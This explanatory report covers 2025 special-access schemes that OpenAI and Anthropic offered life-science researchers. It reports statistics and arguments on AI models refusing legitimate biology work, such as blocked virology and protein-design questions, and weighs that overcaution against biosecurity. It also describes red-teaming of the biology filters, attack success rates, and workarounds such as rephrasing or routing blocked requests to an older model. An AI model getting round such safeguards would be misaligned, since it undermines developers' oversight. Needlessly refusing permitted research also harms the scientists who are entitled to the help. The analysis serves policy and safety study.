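# Special access to frontier AI models for life-science researchers: the 2025 programmes of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers

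## Why did AI developers create special access for life-science researchers in 2025?

In 2025 the companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, began to limit the information about biology that those models would give the public. They worried that a chatbot able to guide a scientist through a difficult experiment could also guide someone trying to build a biological weapon. They offered to lift some of the limits for scientific institutions that passed a check. A developer's scheme for checking customers and then giving them fuller answers is called a trusted access program, and the permission it grants is called a safeguard exemption.

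### Dual-use biology

Knowledge is "dual-use" when it serves legitimate research and could also help someone cause harm. Knowing how to grow viruses for flu vaccines is an example. Manufacturers inject flu virus into fertilised chicken eggs, let it multiply for several days and then draw off the fluid, according to *How Influenza (Flu) Vaccines Are Made*, a public guide from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They kill the virus for the injected vaccine and use a live but weakened one for the nasal spray. Factories have used this method for more than 70 years, but someone making a viral weapon would also need to learn how to grow a virus, and some of the skill carries over from a harmless strain to a dangerous one.

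OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document for a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code, takes this overlap into account when it classifies help with biology. "Biological weaponization" covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use, such as getting around the screening of DNA orders. "High risk dual use biology", the category that OpenAI's special access concerns, covers any help that would meaningfully advance the design, modification, growth or release of a self-replicating agent. OpenAI lists vaccines and drugs among the good uses of such help. General scientific explanation counts as low risk. The CDC's outline of egg-based production would presumably count as general explanation, while a bench protocol detailed enough to follow would be high risk even if a vaccine maker asked for it.

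Blocking AI assistance with biology altogether would also block beneficial research. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a system that can identify a harmful biological mechanism may also be able to identify a therapy. It recommends restricting dangerous capabilities, users and actions rather than whole fields of science, and tying access to verified users and purposes.

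### Why the text of a question is not enough

Whether a biology question is safe to answer often depends on who is asking and why, which the text of the question can't establish. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs the answer, but someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system might need it too. Mentioning a university post in the question doesn't prove who is asking, because an impostor can make the same claim. An adversary can also split a plainly harmful request into a series of ordinary-looking ones.

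OpenAI researchers showed that the wording of a request could determine whether a model answered it. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave two requests to o3, which OpenAI had trained to either comply or refuse. Both asked for the same technical figures for igniting a pyrogen, a material common in fireworks, from a distance. o3 fully answered the version that read like an engineering exercise and refused the version that began by asking how to light the material.

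OpenAI trained GPT-5 to focus more on the safety of its answers and less on the user's apparent motive. Graders scored each answer for safety and helpfulness, and OpenAI multiplied the two scores, so a clearly unsafe answer scored zero however helpful it was. The model learned to answer dual-use questions with general guidance and withhold the working detail. Yuan and colleagues found that this training made answers to dual-use prompts safer. However, *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), which tests models on the same task under different stated intentions, found that a minor rewording could still change their behaviour.

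A developer that restricts answers by their content, whoever is asking, has less need to guess at motives, but a virologist with a real problem then gets the same general guidance as an impostor. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) described this trade-off. By default, the public would get high-level insight, but not the step-by-step instructions or wet-lab troubleshooting (help with experiments that go wrong at the bench) that a novice could misuse. The case for special access starts from the fact that a working laboratory would want both from such a model.

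Wybitul proposed using evidence from outside the conversation, such as an identity check, an institutional affiliation or a government biosafety certificate. If a developer asks for proof only where the model would otherwise refuse, legitimate users lose nothing and gain the option of proving who they are. Wybitul estimated that even a badly calibrated system that demanded proof for every pathogen question would affect about 0.85 per cent of queries.

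That argument is stronger on convenience than on safety, because it relies on checks strict enough to deter nearly all impostors. The proposed system has also not been built. Wybitul concedes that the developer would link named people to sensitive questions, and that researchers in countries that issue no suitable certificate may be shut out.

### High capability, CBRN-3 and ASL-3

Both companies had policies that required stricter safeguards for more capable models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a threshold called High capability. A model reaches it in biology if it could give novices with basic relevant training meaningful help that enables them to create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI committed not to release such a model until it was confident that it had sufficiently reduced the risks.

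Anthropic's threshold is called CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model crosses the threshold when it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (for example, an undergraduate science degree) create or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published the same month, refers instead to obtaining, producing *or* deploying the weapons, which on its face is an easier test to meet.

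Novices matter in both definitions because they far outnumber trained weapon scientists. Anthropic reasoned that a model of this kind could greatly increase the number of people able to do such damage, and saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to offset it. OpenAI also guarded against a model that directly helps experts make or modify known threats, though this second scenario was not the formal threshold. Most working biologists resemble neither kind of attacker, but the safeguards still affect them because they apply to every ordinary account.

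Crossing CBRN-3 obliges Anthropic to apply AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Until May 2025 Anthropic had released all its models under ASL-2, a baseline that included training them to refuse dangerous weapons requests. ASL-3 adds stronger protection on two fronts:

- Deployment measures make the model harder to misuse. The main one is a set of classifiers, separate automated systems that read prompts and answers and block those they judge dangerous. Anthropic aimed them at people seeking sustained help over weeks or months, and at first they covered biological weapons only.
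- Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without any classifier.

The ASL-3 deployment standard also calls for criteria for treating trusted users differently, so exemptions were part of the plan from early on. In October 2024, seven months before it needed a tiered system, Anthropic described one in which it would weigh a partner's trustworthiness and the benefit of the intended use.

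### Acting before the evidence was in

When the restrictions arrived, neither company had shown that its model crossed the line, and neither could rule it out.

Anthropic moved first, with Claude Opus 4. The model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tests that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers reported that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. These results did not prove that Opus 4 had passed the threshold for stricter safeguards, but Anthropic's policy requires the company to act as though a model has passed a threshold unless it can establish that the model is sufficiently far below it. Anthropic therefore launched Opus 4 under ASL-3 while still determining whether the model needed it, and kept the option of returning to ASL-2. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025)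 described the possibility of AI helping individuals to get and use such weapons as "uncertain and not yet empirically established".

OpenAI followed in July, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High capability. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In June it had still placed o3 below the High level but expected upcoming models to reach it.

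The test results that OpenAI published were mixed. On questions about laboratory know-how that is rarely written down, every model tested beat 63 per cent, the 80th percentile for PhD-level experts, but none beat the 80 per cent that experts reached by consensus. When asked to find and fix errors in laboratory protocols without multiple-choice options, all the models did worse than the median expert, who scored 42 per cent. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, set ten hard questions that required wide reading of the literature. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3.

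OpenAI also had seven outside experts spend three to five hours each with a version of the agent that did not refuse requests. They found that it might reduce days of research to minutes, but that it also made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. They thought it would most help people who already had some laboratory experience and judgement, such as graduate students and researchers moving into a new field. This makes safeguards harder to design, because that description fits legitimate users at least as well as the people the safeguards are meant to stop.

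OpenAI took precautions because its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and it believed that enough new steps, each of which looked minor by itself, could carry a model over it. Fortune (2025) reported that Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, acknowledged the lack of definitive evidence, and quoted a colleague who said that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". Three weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) applied the same precaution, in almost the same words, to the reasoning version of GPT-5.

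Further evidence did not quickly settle how much biological risk the models posed. Anthropic (2026) later described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now passed most of the biology tests that are quick and easy to run, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results were not strong evidence that it was high. Anthropic had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

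When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it kept its commitment to at least ASL-3 protections at its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research group. The precaution is defensible because too little protection could cause catastrophic and irreversible harm. But it means researchers must ask for exemptions from limits that nobody has shown to be necessary, and they may have to keep asking for a long time.

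### Four things called access

Developers used the word "access" in 2025 for four different arrangements. Only a safeguard exemption changes what the model will answer.

A safeguard exemption gives an approved customer biology answers that the developer withholds from the public. Anthropic exempted vetted organisations from certain classifier blocks. OpenAI planned a less restricted version of its models that would answer dual-use questions in detail but still refuse weaponization requests. Anthropic recognised that attackers might exploit trusted users' exemptions, but thought this unlikely given its other safeguards.

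Claude for Life Sciences is an enterprise package for drug companies, biotechnology firms and research organisations. It links Claude to services that laboratories already use, such as the research-records platform Benchling and the PubMed index of biomedical papers, and adds ready-made prompts and support from specialists. Anthropic did not mention loosening the biology safeguards when it announced the product.

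Anthropic's AI for Science programme gives researchers free credits for its API, the interface through which other software calls the model. The credits reduce what researchers pay to use the model but don't change how classifiers screen their questions.

Early testing lets chosen scientists try a tool before its general release and report on how well it works. The developer can keep every biology restriction in place while they use it.

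One laboratory could have several of these arrangements at once, so a list of launch customers or grant winners does not show who holds an exemption.

The main announcements fell within five months of 2025:

- 22 May: Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4, activates ASL-3 and describes exemptions for vetted users.
- 18 June: OpenAI publishes its plans for biology and says it is developing a way to give vetted institutions its most helpful models.
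- 17 July: OpenAI releases ChatGPT agent, the first model it treats as High capability in biology, and says that a trusted access program is under construction.
- 7 August: OpenAI releases GPT-5 and gives the planned scheme a name, the Life Science Research Special Access Program.
- 20 October: Anthropic launches Claude for Life Sciences, which Buntz (2025), in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences*, reported the same day.

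## What did the 2025 biology safeguards block, and how much legitimate research did they catch?

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both ran their models with automated filters that they expected would block some legitimate research. Their safety documents include several measures of how often this happened in tests, but not the share of working researchers' questions that went unanswered, which is the figure a laboratory would most want.

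### A question's path through ChatGPT agent

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all requests for help with weaponization and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. This training shapes the model's replies before any filter does. If a vaccine researcher asked why a virus culture was giving a poor yield and wanted a corrected protocol, the model would probably explain in general terms why cultures fail but leave out the instructions that might fix the problem.

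OpenAI uses two automated checks in addition to training. A fast topic classifier first checks whether the material concerns biology. If it does, a second model, the reasoning monitor, assigns it to one of OpenAI's three main classes of biological content, if any applies: weaponization, high-risk dual-use biology (which expressly includes vaccine and drug work) or low-risk dual-use biology.

An ordinary user should receive only answers in the low-risk class, which are explanations too general to directly equip someone to run a laboratory experiment, do computer-based research or buy genetic engineering materials. The two filters scan all of the agent's traffic, including the user's messages, the model's calls to outside tools and the final answer. If the training failed and the model wrote a full protocol for the vaccine researcher, the monitor should still block it.

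The remaining layer acts on accounts. Automated systems and human reviewers, including experts on biological threats, look for users who are trying to create a weapon. OpenAI bans these users, tries to stop them returning under new accounts, and may notify the police in extreme cases. To test this layer, OpenAI sent two days of traffic from its red-teamers (people recruited to attack the safeguards) through the review process. Every active red-teamer was placed in the high-risk queue, and staff banned all of their accounts. The red-teamers were deliberately seeking forbidden material, so the test does not measure how often reviewers would ban a scientist doing ordinary work.

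In August OpenAI extended the same arrangement to the reasoning versions of GPT-5, including their use through the API. In the API, it could hold back an answer to a flagged user until the monitor had cleared it, or cut off an answer partway through. Because GPT-5 used the same filter models as ChatGPT agent, OpenAI reprinted the earlier test results instead of testing the filters again.

### OpenAI's test results

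OpenAI first measured how often the agent's training produced safe responses without the filters, which had to catch the rest. Red-teamers with relevant PhDs wrote prompts designed to draw out forbidden detail, and the agent responded safely to 87.9 per cent of them, compared with 77.9 per cent for the earlier model o4-mini. On a sample of risky prompts that resembled real traffic, the agent responded safely to 96.9 per cent.

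OpenAI reported the recall and precision of each filter. Recall is the share of relevant material that the filter catches, and precision is the share of flagged material that is relevant.

The topic classifier had a recall of 0.960 and a precision of 0.737 on a machine-labelled sample representative of everyday traffic. OpenAI had set it to catch at least 95 per cent of biology content. About a quarter of what it flagged was not biology, but these errors affect users little because a flag only sends the material to the reasoning monitor.

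The reasoning monitor's errors matter more, because it determines what the user sees. It had a recall of 0.838 and a precision of 0.647 on a test set that OpenAI deliberately made hard. The set included attacks that had evaded an earlier version of the monitor and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk biology. Biology experts labelled each example.

OpenAI acknowledged that it had favoured recall over precision and that the safeguards would sometimes block safe uses. Experts don't always agree on where to draw the line between the classes, and OpenAI thought that in those grey areas its policy was more likely to refuse something harmless than to release something dangerous.

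Sixteen red-teamers with relevant PhDs sent OpenAI 179 submissions, of which they considered 110 unsafe and 69 safe but worth a second look. In 25 of the 69, the model appeared needlessly conservative in a safe conversation about biology. That is 14 per cent of all submissions, but it isn't an error rate, because the red-teamers chose what to submit. Their task was to extract dangerous material, so they had little reason to record every harmless question that went unanswered. Sixteen submissions scored above OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. OpenAI said that before release it had either fixed the problem or concluded on review that its policy allowed the content.

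OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent would help novices with its safeguards in place. People with scientific or technical training outside biology answered questions about producing two biological agents, once with search engines and other ordinary resources and once with ChatGPT agent as well. With ChatGPT agent, the average score rose from 44.7 to 50.5 per cent for one biological agent and fell from 37.8 to 36.9 per cent for the other. The study was only large enough to detect a large effect, and it found none. Nobody took the quiz with an unprotected version of the model, so it is unclear how much of the result was due to the safeguards and how much to the model's limits.

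### What a precision of 0.647 means

Of every 1,000 items that the reasoning monitor flagged in the test, about 647 belonged in the blocked classes and about 353 did not. Among the scientists whom ChatGPT blocked, the share who had asked for something harmless could be higher or lower, because precision depends on the mix of material that a filter checks.

Let *p* be the share of the material that should be blocked, *r* the monitor's recall, and *f* the share of harmless material that it flags by mistake. Then:

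precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

OpenAI chose *p* when it assembled the test set, and it did not publish *f*. Both would differ in live traffic. Dangerous requests are presumably much rarer there, which would lower precision. But most harmless biology questions are much easier to recognise than the borderline cases in the test, which would raise it.

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 conversations about biology, 100 contain material that the monitor should block. At a recall of 0.838, it catches about 84 of them. If it also flags 1 per cent of the harmless conversations, it makes 999 mistakes and its precision is about 8 per cent. If it flags only one harmless conversation in 10,000, it makes about ten mistakes and its precision is about 89 per cent. OpenAI's published results are compatible with a wide range of values for *f*, the chance that a harmless question gets blocked, which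 is the figure that matters to a researcher.

Precision also leaves out much of the legitimate research that the monitor blocks. The monitor is meant to catch high-risk dual-use help as well as weaponization, and the high-risk class includes vaccine work. If the monitor blocks a detailed protocol that a vaccine maker requested, OpenAI's scoring counts the block as correct and would include it in the 647. Even a perfectly accurate monitor would withhold that protocol, so better classifiers can solve only part of the problem. The rest requires a different policy or a way to treat the vaccine maker differently from the public.

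### How Anthropic built its classifiers

For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic built real-time filters that it calls Constitutional Classifiers. It first wrote a "constitution" that sorted uses of the model into three groups: prohibited uses, uses that might be acceptable but were also relevant to weapons, and uses that were clearly fine. It then generated artificial prompts and answers for each group and trained language models on them to block the harmful exchanges and let the permitted ones through. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons.

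Anthropic described the safeguards' target as narrow. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo's report for TIME on the day of the launch, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said that some biological weapons might kill people without causing a pandemic, and that Anthropic was not trying to block every such misuse. Kaplan also had a commercial reason to avoid blocking too much, since a less helpful Claude would be less competitive with its rivals.

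Anthropic noted that its classifiers often stopped people looking up single, widely available facts, although it had not designed them to do so. It called false positives inevitable and expected them to affect only a narrow range of traffic. That may well have been true of Claude's traffic as a whole, most of which has nothing to do with pathogens, but the affected range could include most of a virologist's work.

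Before the launch, Anthropic tested whether the classifiers' coverage was broad enough by running them on three sets of biology questions. It counted a question as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the question itself or a sample answer.

- They blocked 72.3 per cent of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about solving practical problems in virology experiments.
- They blocked 64.6 per cent of WMDP, a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions that researchers use as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge.
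- They blocked 100 per cent of the material from Anthropic's own trial of whether Claude could help people plan a biological attack.

The classifiers also blocked 99.7 per cent of 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions. They therefore stopped nearly all of the material closest to what Anthropic feared. The virology result is harder to interpret.

### Coverage for the developer, lost help for the virologist

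Anthropic treated a blocked virology question as a success. The Virology Capabilities Test measures the practical skill that novices lack, so a filter that let such questions through would give a would-be attacker expert advice. Anthropic did not expect to block every item, because the two public question sets omitted the material most directly relevant to weapons.

The classifiers blocked nearly three-quarters of a test set whose creators had already removed some of the clearly hazardous content, which suggests that the safeguards also hinder legitimate research. Virologists ask much the same kind of question when an experiment fails, and a model's answer could help them. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) note in *RefusalBench* that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on the test, even though the experts answered questions in their own specialities.

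The 72 per cent refusal rate comes from a set of difficult problems about dual-use methods. Virologists also draft grant applications, analyse data and read papers, so the rate may not hold for everything they asked Claude. The result does show that Anthropic was willing to block most questions of a kind that legitimate virologists ask.

A different experiment produced something closer to a false-positive rate. Anthropic tested how quickly it could repair the classifiers after someone bypassed them. It took about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks, divided them by date, and retrained a classifier on machine-written variations of the older half. The success rate of the newer attacks fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent, but false positives on GPQA-bio, a set of graduate-level biology questions, rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. Anthropic thought the retrained classifier was probably blocking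 more general biology, and believed training on more examples of harmless advanced biology could correct this.

The rise is small. GPQA has about 105 biology questions, so if Anthropic used all of them, the retrained classifier blocked about four more. The starting rate is more striking, because even before retraining the classifier blocked more than one in six questions from a set that tests scientific knowledge. Neither figure describes live traffic, and Anthropic was aiming for fewer false positives in the classifiers it released than in the research versions its red-teamers had attacked. But in this experiment, the quickest way to close a gap in the filter also made it block more ordinary biology questions, which shows why stopping misuse conflicts with allowing legitimate research.

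### What outside testers found in 2026

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), an independent test from SecureBio, put 542 questions to 52 models. Specialists had written 398 risky questions that a public model should refuse and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. Claude Opus 4 refused just over 90 per cent of the risky questions, and Anthropic's heavily protected models of that generation answered between 86 and 89 per cent of the harmless ones. GPT-5 refused 73.4 per cent of the risky questions and answered about 98 per cent or more of the harmless ones.

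On this test, Anthropic's stricter filters blocked more of the dangerous material, but also more than one in ten harmless questions. Most of the harmless questions that the strictest models refused were borderline, such as general questions about risky subjects. Marshall and colleagues also found that Claude models were more likely than those of other developers to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

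As with OpenAI's monitor, a refusal scored as correct in this test can still block legitimate research. Of the 398 risky questions, 149 concern dual-use biomedical research that Marshall and colleagues think verified scientists should be able to ask about. The graders also counted a general answer as a refusal if it lacked the substance requested. GPT-5 tends to answer dual-use questions in outline, so its answers would often have counted as refusals, and a scientist who needed the detail would see them the same way.

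Weidener and colleagues found far more over-blocking in protein design. They wrote 47 tasks, each in three versions that differed mainly in the protein involved. The benign version might ask for a molecule that binds to a human protein, while the borderline version named a protein from a dangerous microbe such as the tuberculosis bacterium. The dual-use version involved a toxin or one of the most tightly regulated pathogens. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, refused 32.9 per cent of the benign requests, 91.9 per cent of the borderline ones and all of the dual-use ones.

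The refusal rate for benign prompts is two to three times the rate that Marshall and colleagues measured, and different kinds of questions probably explain much of the gap. Many of SecureBio's harmless questions are short and conceptual, whereas the protein-design prompts ask for a working procedure. A laboratory that used Claude to explain a paper would have met the filters much less often than one that used it to design molecules. Almost all the refusals by the four Claude models in the study cited safety policy in general terms, which Weidener and colleagues took as a sign of a standard filter rather than case-by-case judgement. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) also traced most refusals to the developers' filters. In its test, 2026 models refused between 7 and 74 per cent of routine tasks adapted from published research.

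These studies are only approximate evidence about 2025, because developers can change a model's safeguards after releasing it. When Marshall and colleagues repeated their test on four newer models a few weeks later, the share of risky questions refused changed by 12 to 28 percentage points for three of them. The answers to harmless questions barely changed.

### Anthropic's advice to blocked users

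By autumn 2025 Anthropic had evidence that its classifiers were interrupting legitimate work. When it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3, it announced that it had cut false positives by a factor of ten since first describing the classifiers and by a factor of two since launching Opus 4. Most of the improvement, a factor of five, therefore came before that launch. Anthropic did not give a starting rate in the announcement, so it is unknown how many legitimate requests were still being blocked.

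It is also unclear how much of the improvement reached biologists, because some false positives had nothing to do with biology. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, a help page for software developers, warned that encoded data could set off the filters, including the strings of characters that programmers use to identify versions of their code. Fixing such errors would reduce the total number of false positives without unblocking any questions about viruses.

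The page listed several remedies for blocked customers. They could simplify their instructions to the model and, if their product did not specifically need biological or chemical information, rephrase requests to avoid those subjects. They could also switch to Claude Sonnet 4, an older model with different safeguards, or write software that detected a block, sent the request to Sonnet 4 automatically and logged the incident. This last option was an early form of fallback, in which a less capable model answers a request that the stronger model's filters have blocked, though in 2025 API customers had to build it themselves.

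Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* gave similar advice to people using the Claude app. They could continue a blocked conversation with Sonnet 4, rephrase the question or explain their legitimate purpose.

The advice to rephrase made sense for a company whose accounting software had triggered a biology filter, but it was useless to a biologist. Switching to Sonnet 4 was more practical. In the SecureBio test, Marshall and colleagues found that Sonnet 4 refused only 28.1 per cent of the risky questions, compared with just over 90 per cent for Sonnet 4.5, so Sonnet 4 would probably have answered many of the questions that the newer model blocked. Anthropic considered Sonnet 4 less dangerous, mainly because it was less capable, and so could offer it as an alternative.

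The researcher therefore got an answer from a less capable model. Anthropic reported that experts in medicine, science and engineering found Sonnet 4.5's specialist knowledge dramatically better than that of older models. The older model may have been good enough for routine questions, but researchers who needed the newer model's full ability on restricted topics had to contact Anthropic's support team and ask about exemptions for vetted users.

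## What did OpenAI announce, and who could apply?

OpenAI announced an exemption for biologists before building it, and revised the offer over the summer of 2025. A help page explained how to request access, but only institutions with a contract could apply, which excluded scientists who paid for ChatGPT themselves.

### How the promise changed

OpenAI first made the promise in a brief passage near the end of its June post about biology. It wrote that it was developing "policy and content-level protocols" to give vetted institutions access to "maximally helpful models" for advancing the biological sciences. It mentioned partnerships to develop diagnostics, new testing methods and countermeasures (vaccines, drugs and other defences against a biological threat). It gave no start date and did not say what an institution would have to prove.

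Taken literally, "maximally helpful" could describe a model with no biology restrictions. OpenAI has such models, the "helpful-only" versions that it gives to testers, but considers them dangerous. When it released ChatGPT agent, it said it had added security controls to reduce the risk of someone stealing a helpful-only model.

OpenAI set a very strict standard for its public models at the time. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that 99 per cent accuracy in detecting and preventing harmful use would not be enough and that the company needed "near perfection". Special access works against that goal, because approved customers receive material that the filters would otherwise block. OpenAI would have to rely more on choosing those customers well and monitoring how they used the model.

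In July OpenAI developed its June promise into a trusted access program for ChatGPT agent. Approved customers would get a "less restricted version of Agent" that answered dual-use questions in detail but still blocked weaponization. OpenAI said it would consider an applicant's biosafety and security controls and intended use. In June it had written about institutions, but now it referred to "vetted and trusted customers" in areas such as biodefense and the life sciences.

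OpenAI's July wording leaves unclear whether anyone could apply yet. The company wrote that it was still building the program, but described its assessment of applicants in the present tense, as if it were already making decisions.

In the GPT-5 system card of 7 August, OpenAI repeated the July paragraph almost word for word and still said it was "building" the scheme. It added the scheme's name, Life Science Research Special Access Program, and referred to two models, gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini, instead of ChatGPT agent.

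GPT-5 is a system of several models. OpenAI said at the launch that a fast model called gpt-5-main answers most questions, a slower reasoning model called gpt-5-thinking handles harder ones, and a router chooses between them. Smaller "mini" versions take over when a user reaches a usage limit. OpenAI applied its biology safeguards to gpt-5-thinking and its mini version, so scientists would most need an exemption for these two models. OpenAI did not mention gpt-5-thinking-pro, a setting that uses extra computation for each answer, although the same safeguards covered it. It also did not say whether customers could still expect a less restricted ChatGPT agent.

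The fullest account of the scheme is a short OpenAI help page, *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. It refers to the June post as recent, so OpenAI probably wrote it in the summer of 2025. OpenAI acknowledged that its standard safeguards could create "high friction for some researchers" and offered "a less restricted version of our services". This wording no longer tied the exemption to particular models and could cover later ones. The offer was more cautious in other respects. Approved customers would get "more detailed" answers on dual-use subjects, rather than the "detailed" ones promised in the system cards, and OpenAI would block "other acute risks", which it did not define, as well as weaponization. In July 2026 the page still began with the words "We are building".

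### The terms and the gaps in them

An institution that wanted to apply would have found answers to only some of its questions:

| Question | OpenAI's published answer |
|---|---|
| Who can apply? | "Select institutions" that have a service agreement with OpenAI |
| How do they apply? | They ask their account representative for an application |
| What does OpenAI consider? | Governance and safety indicators, including biosafety controls, security controls and the intended use |
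| How does it score them? | None |
| How long does a decision take? | None |
| Can a rejected applicant appeal? | None |
| What does approval change? | The models may give more detailed answers on dual-use subjects |
| What stays blocked? | Weaponization and "other acute risks" |
| What other rules still apply? | OpenAI's Usage Policies, with close monitoring for abuse |
| Who has received access? | None |

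OpenAI sells to organisations under a contract called a service agreement. Customers could accept the standard version that OpenAI introduced in May 2025 by clicking "I agree", so this requirement was easy to meet. The need for an account representative may have been a bigger obstacle. A company that negotiates a large contract would normally have a named contact, but one that signs up online might not, and OpenAI described no other way to apply. The word "select" also meant that even a customer with a contract and a representative had no right to a place.

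OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for software developers using GPT-5 and later models, directs life-science customers to the help page "to see if you meet criteria". The only criterion they could check for themselves was whether they had a service agreement. OpenAI did not say what it meant by "biosafety controls", which might be a laboratory's containment level, its staff's training or the approval of a biosafety committee. It also did not say whether strength in one area could make up for weakness in another.

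There is a reasonable case for keeping detailed scoring rules private, because an impostor could use them to prepare a convincing application. In June, OpenAI said it was withholding details of its safeguards that might help people get around them. That argument does not apply to decision times or appeals. A laboratory with a failing experiment would need to know whether to expect an answer in days or months, and publishing the usual wait would help an attacker very little.

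Under the services agreement, the two sides first try to settle disputes informally and then go to binding arbitration. But the agreement includes no promise of special access, so a rejected applicant would probably have little to dispute.

OpenAI also did not explain how it would loosen the restrictions. Switching off the filters would not have been enough, because OpenAI had also trained the GPT-5 thinking models to withhold detailed dual-use help. An approved customer would therefore need a model that behaved differently and a filter that allowed high-risk dual-use answers but blocked weaponization. The reasoning monitor already classifies the two separately, so OpenAI could in principle block only one. However, OpenAI published results on how well the monitor separated both classes from other biology, but not on how well it distinguished weaponization from dual-use research, which is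 the distinction that matters most once a customer has an exemption.

Special access also differed from the identity checks that came with GPT-5. OpenAI said it might require developers to provide identity or payment information before using the thinking models through the API. A developer who complied would get the ordinary model, with all its biology restrictions.

### The biodefense summit and Los Alamos

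Several organisations worked with OpenAI on biology or used its models for research in 2025, but OpenAI did not name any of them as a recipient of special access.

In the June post, OpenAI said it would host a biodefense summit in July for selected government researchers and non-governmental organisations to discuss dual-use risks and how its models could speed up research. OpenAI also hoped to deepen its partnerships with the United States and allied governments, and to learn how AI could support work on countermeasures and new therapies.

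Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the Axios report named anyone who would attend the summit or linked an invitation to an exemption. Government biodefense researchers were obvious candidates for special access, since OpenAI soon listed biodefense among the fields it had in mind, but attending the summit would not show that they received it. OpenAI's 2026 announcement, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, reviewed the company's earlier biosecurity work but did not mention the summit.

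OpenAI's work with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government nuclear weapons laboratory that also does biological research, is better documented. The partnership began with a study of whether models such as GPT-4o could help people carry out tasks in a physical laboratory. OpenAI said the study would use the models' vision and voice abilities, so that a person at the bench could show the model what was happening and talk to it.

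Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) describes how non-experts, guided by an AI model, learned to engineer *E. coli* to produce insulin, which they then purified. OpenAI provided the models and explained how they worked, while Los Alamos contributed technical expertise and helped design the experiment. Los Alamos reported that the findings showed ways AI could improve novices' skills for both beneficial and potentially malicious work, but its summary gave no success rates.

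The experiment was meant to study how people use AI in a laboratory. Los Alamos did not mention special access or say whether the participants used a model with the normal restrictions. The experiment illustrates how broad OpenAI's public restrictions could be. In June OpenAI listed genetic engineering among the dual-use subjects on which its models should avoid giving actionable steps. A strict reading of that policy would limit help with making insulin in *E. coli*, one of the oldest commercial uses of genetic engineering.

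In *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (December 2025), OpenAI reported that it had also deployed reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for researchers across the US nuclear security laboratories. It also reported holding an event at which more than 1,000 scientists at nine national laboratories tried its models on problems from their own fields. OpenAI did not mention an exemption from its biology safeguards in either case. The models on Venado may well have followed different rules from ChatGPT, but OpenAI did not describe those rules.

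This doesn't prove that nobody had special access. Under the standard services agreement, neither side can name the other or make any public statement about their relationship without written permission. A drug company might not want competitors to know which pathogens it was studying, and OpenAI might not want to give attackers a list of accounts to target.

Despite these concerns, OpenAI did name organisations later. In its 2026 biodefense announcement, OpenAI said it was extending access to GPT-Rosalind, its restricted life-science model, to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development. OpenAI could presumably have asked permission to name a customer in 2025 too, so the lack of names is weak evidence that the earlier program had few participants, or none that wanted publicity.

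### A vaccine company with an enterprise contract

A hypothetical vaccine company buys ChatGPT Enterprise for its staff in autumn 2025. Its virologists ask GPT-5 to work out why a virus is growing poorly in culture and correct their protocol, but the model gives only general advice. The company is an institution with a service agreement, so it meets the one clear condition and can ask its account representative for an application.

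A vaccine manufacturer would probably have good evidence to offer. It already has to satisfy regulators that it handles live viruses safely, so it could describe its containment laboratories and staff training. It could also explain who would have access to the less restricted model and how it would detect a stolen login. Its intended use is the kind of beneficial dual-use work the exemption was meant for. But the company would not know how OpenAI would weigh its evidence or when to expect a decision.

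If OpenAI approved the application, the model should provide the corrected protocol. It would still refuse requests for help with weaponization, such as getting around a supplier's screening of DNA orders.

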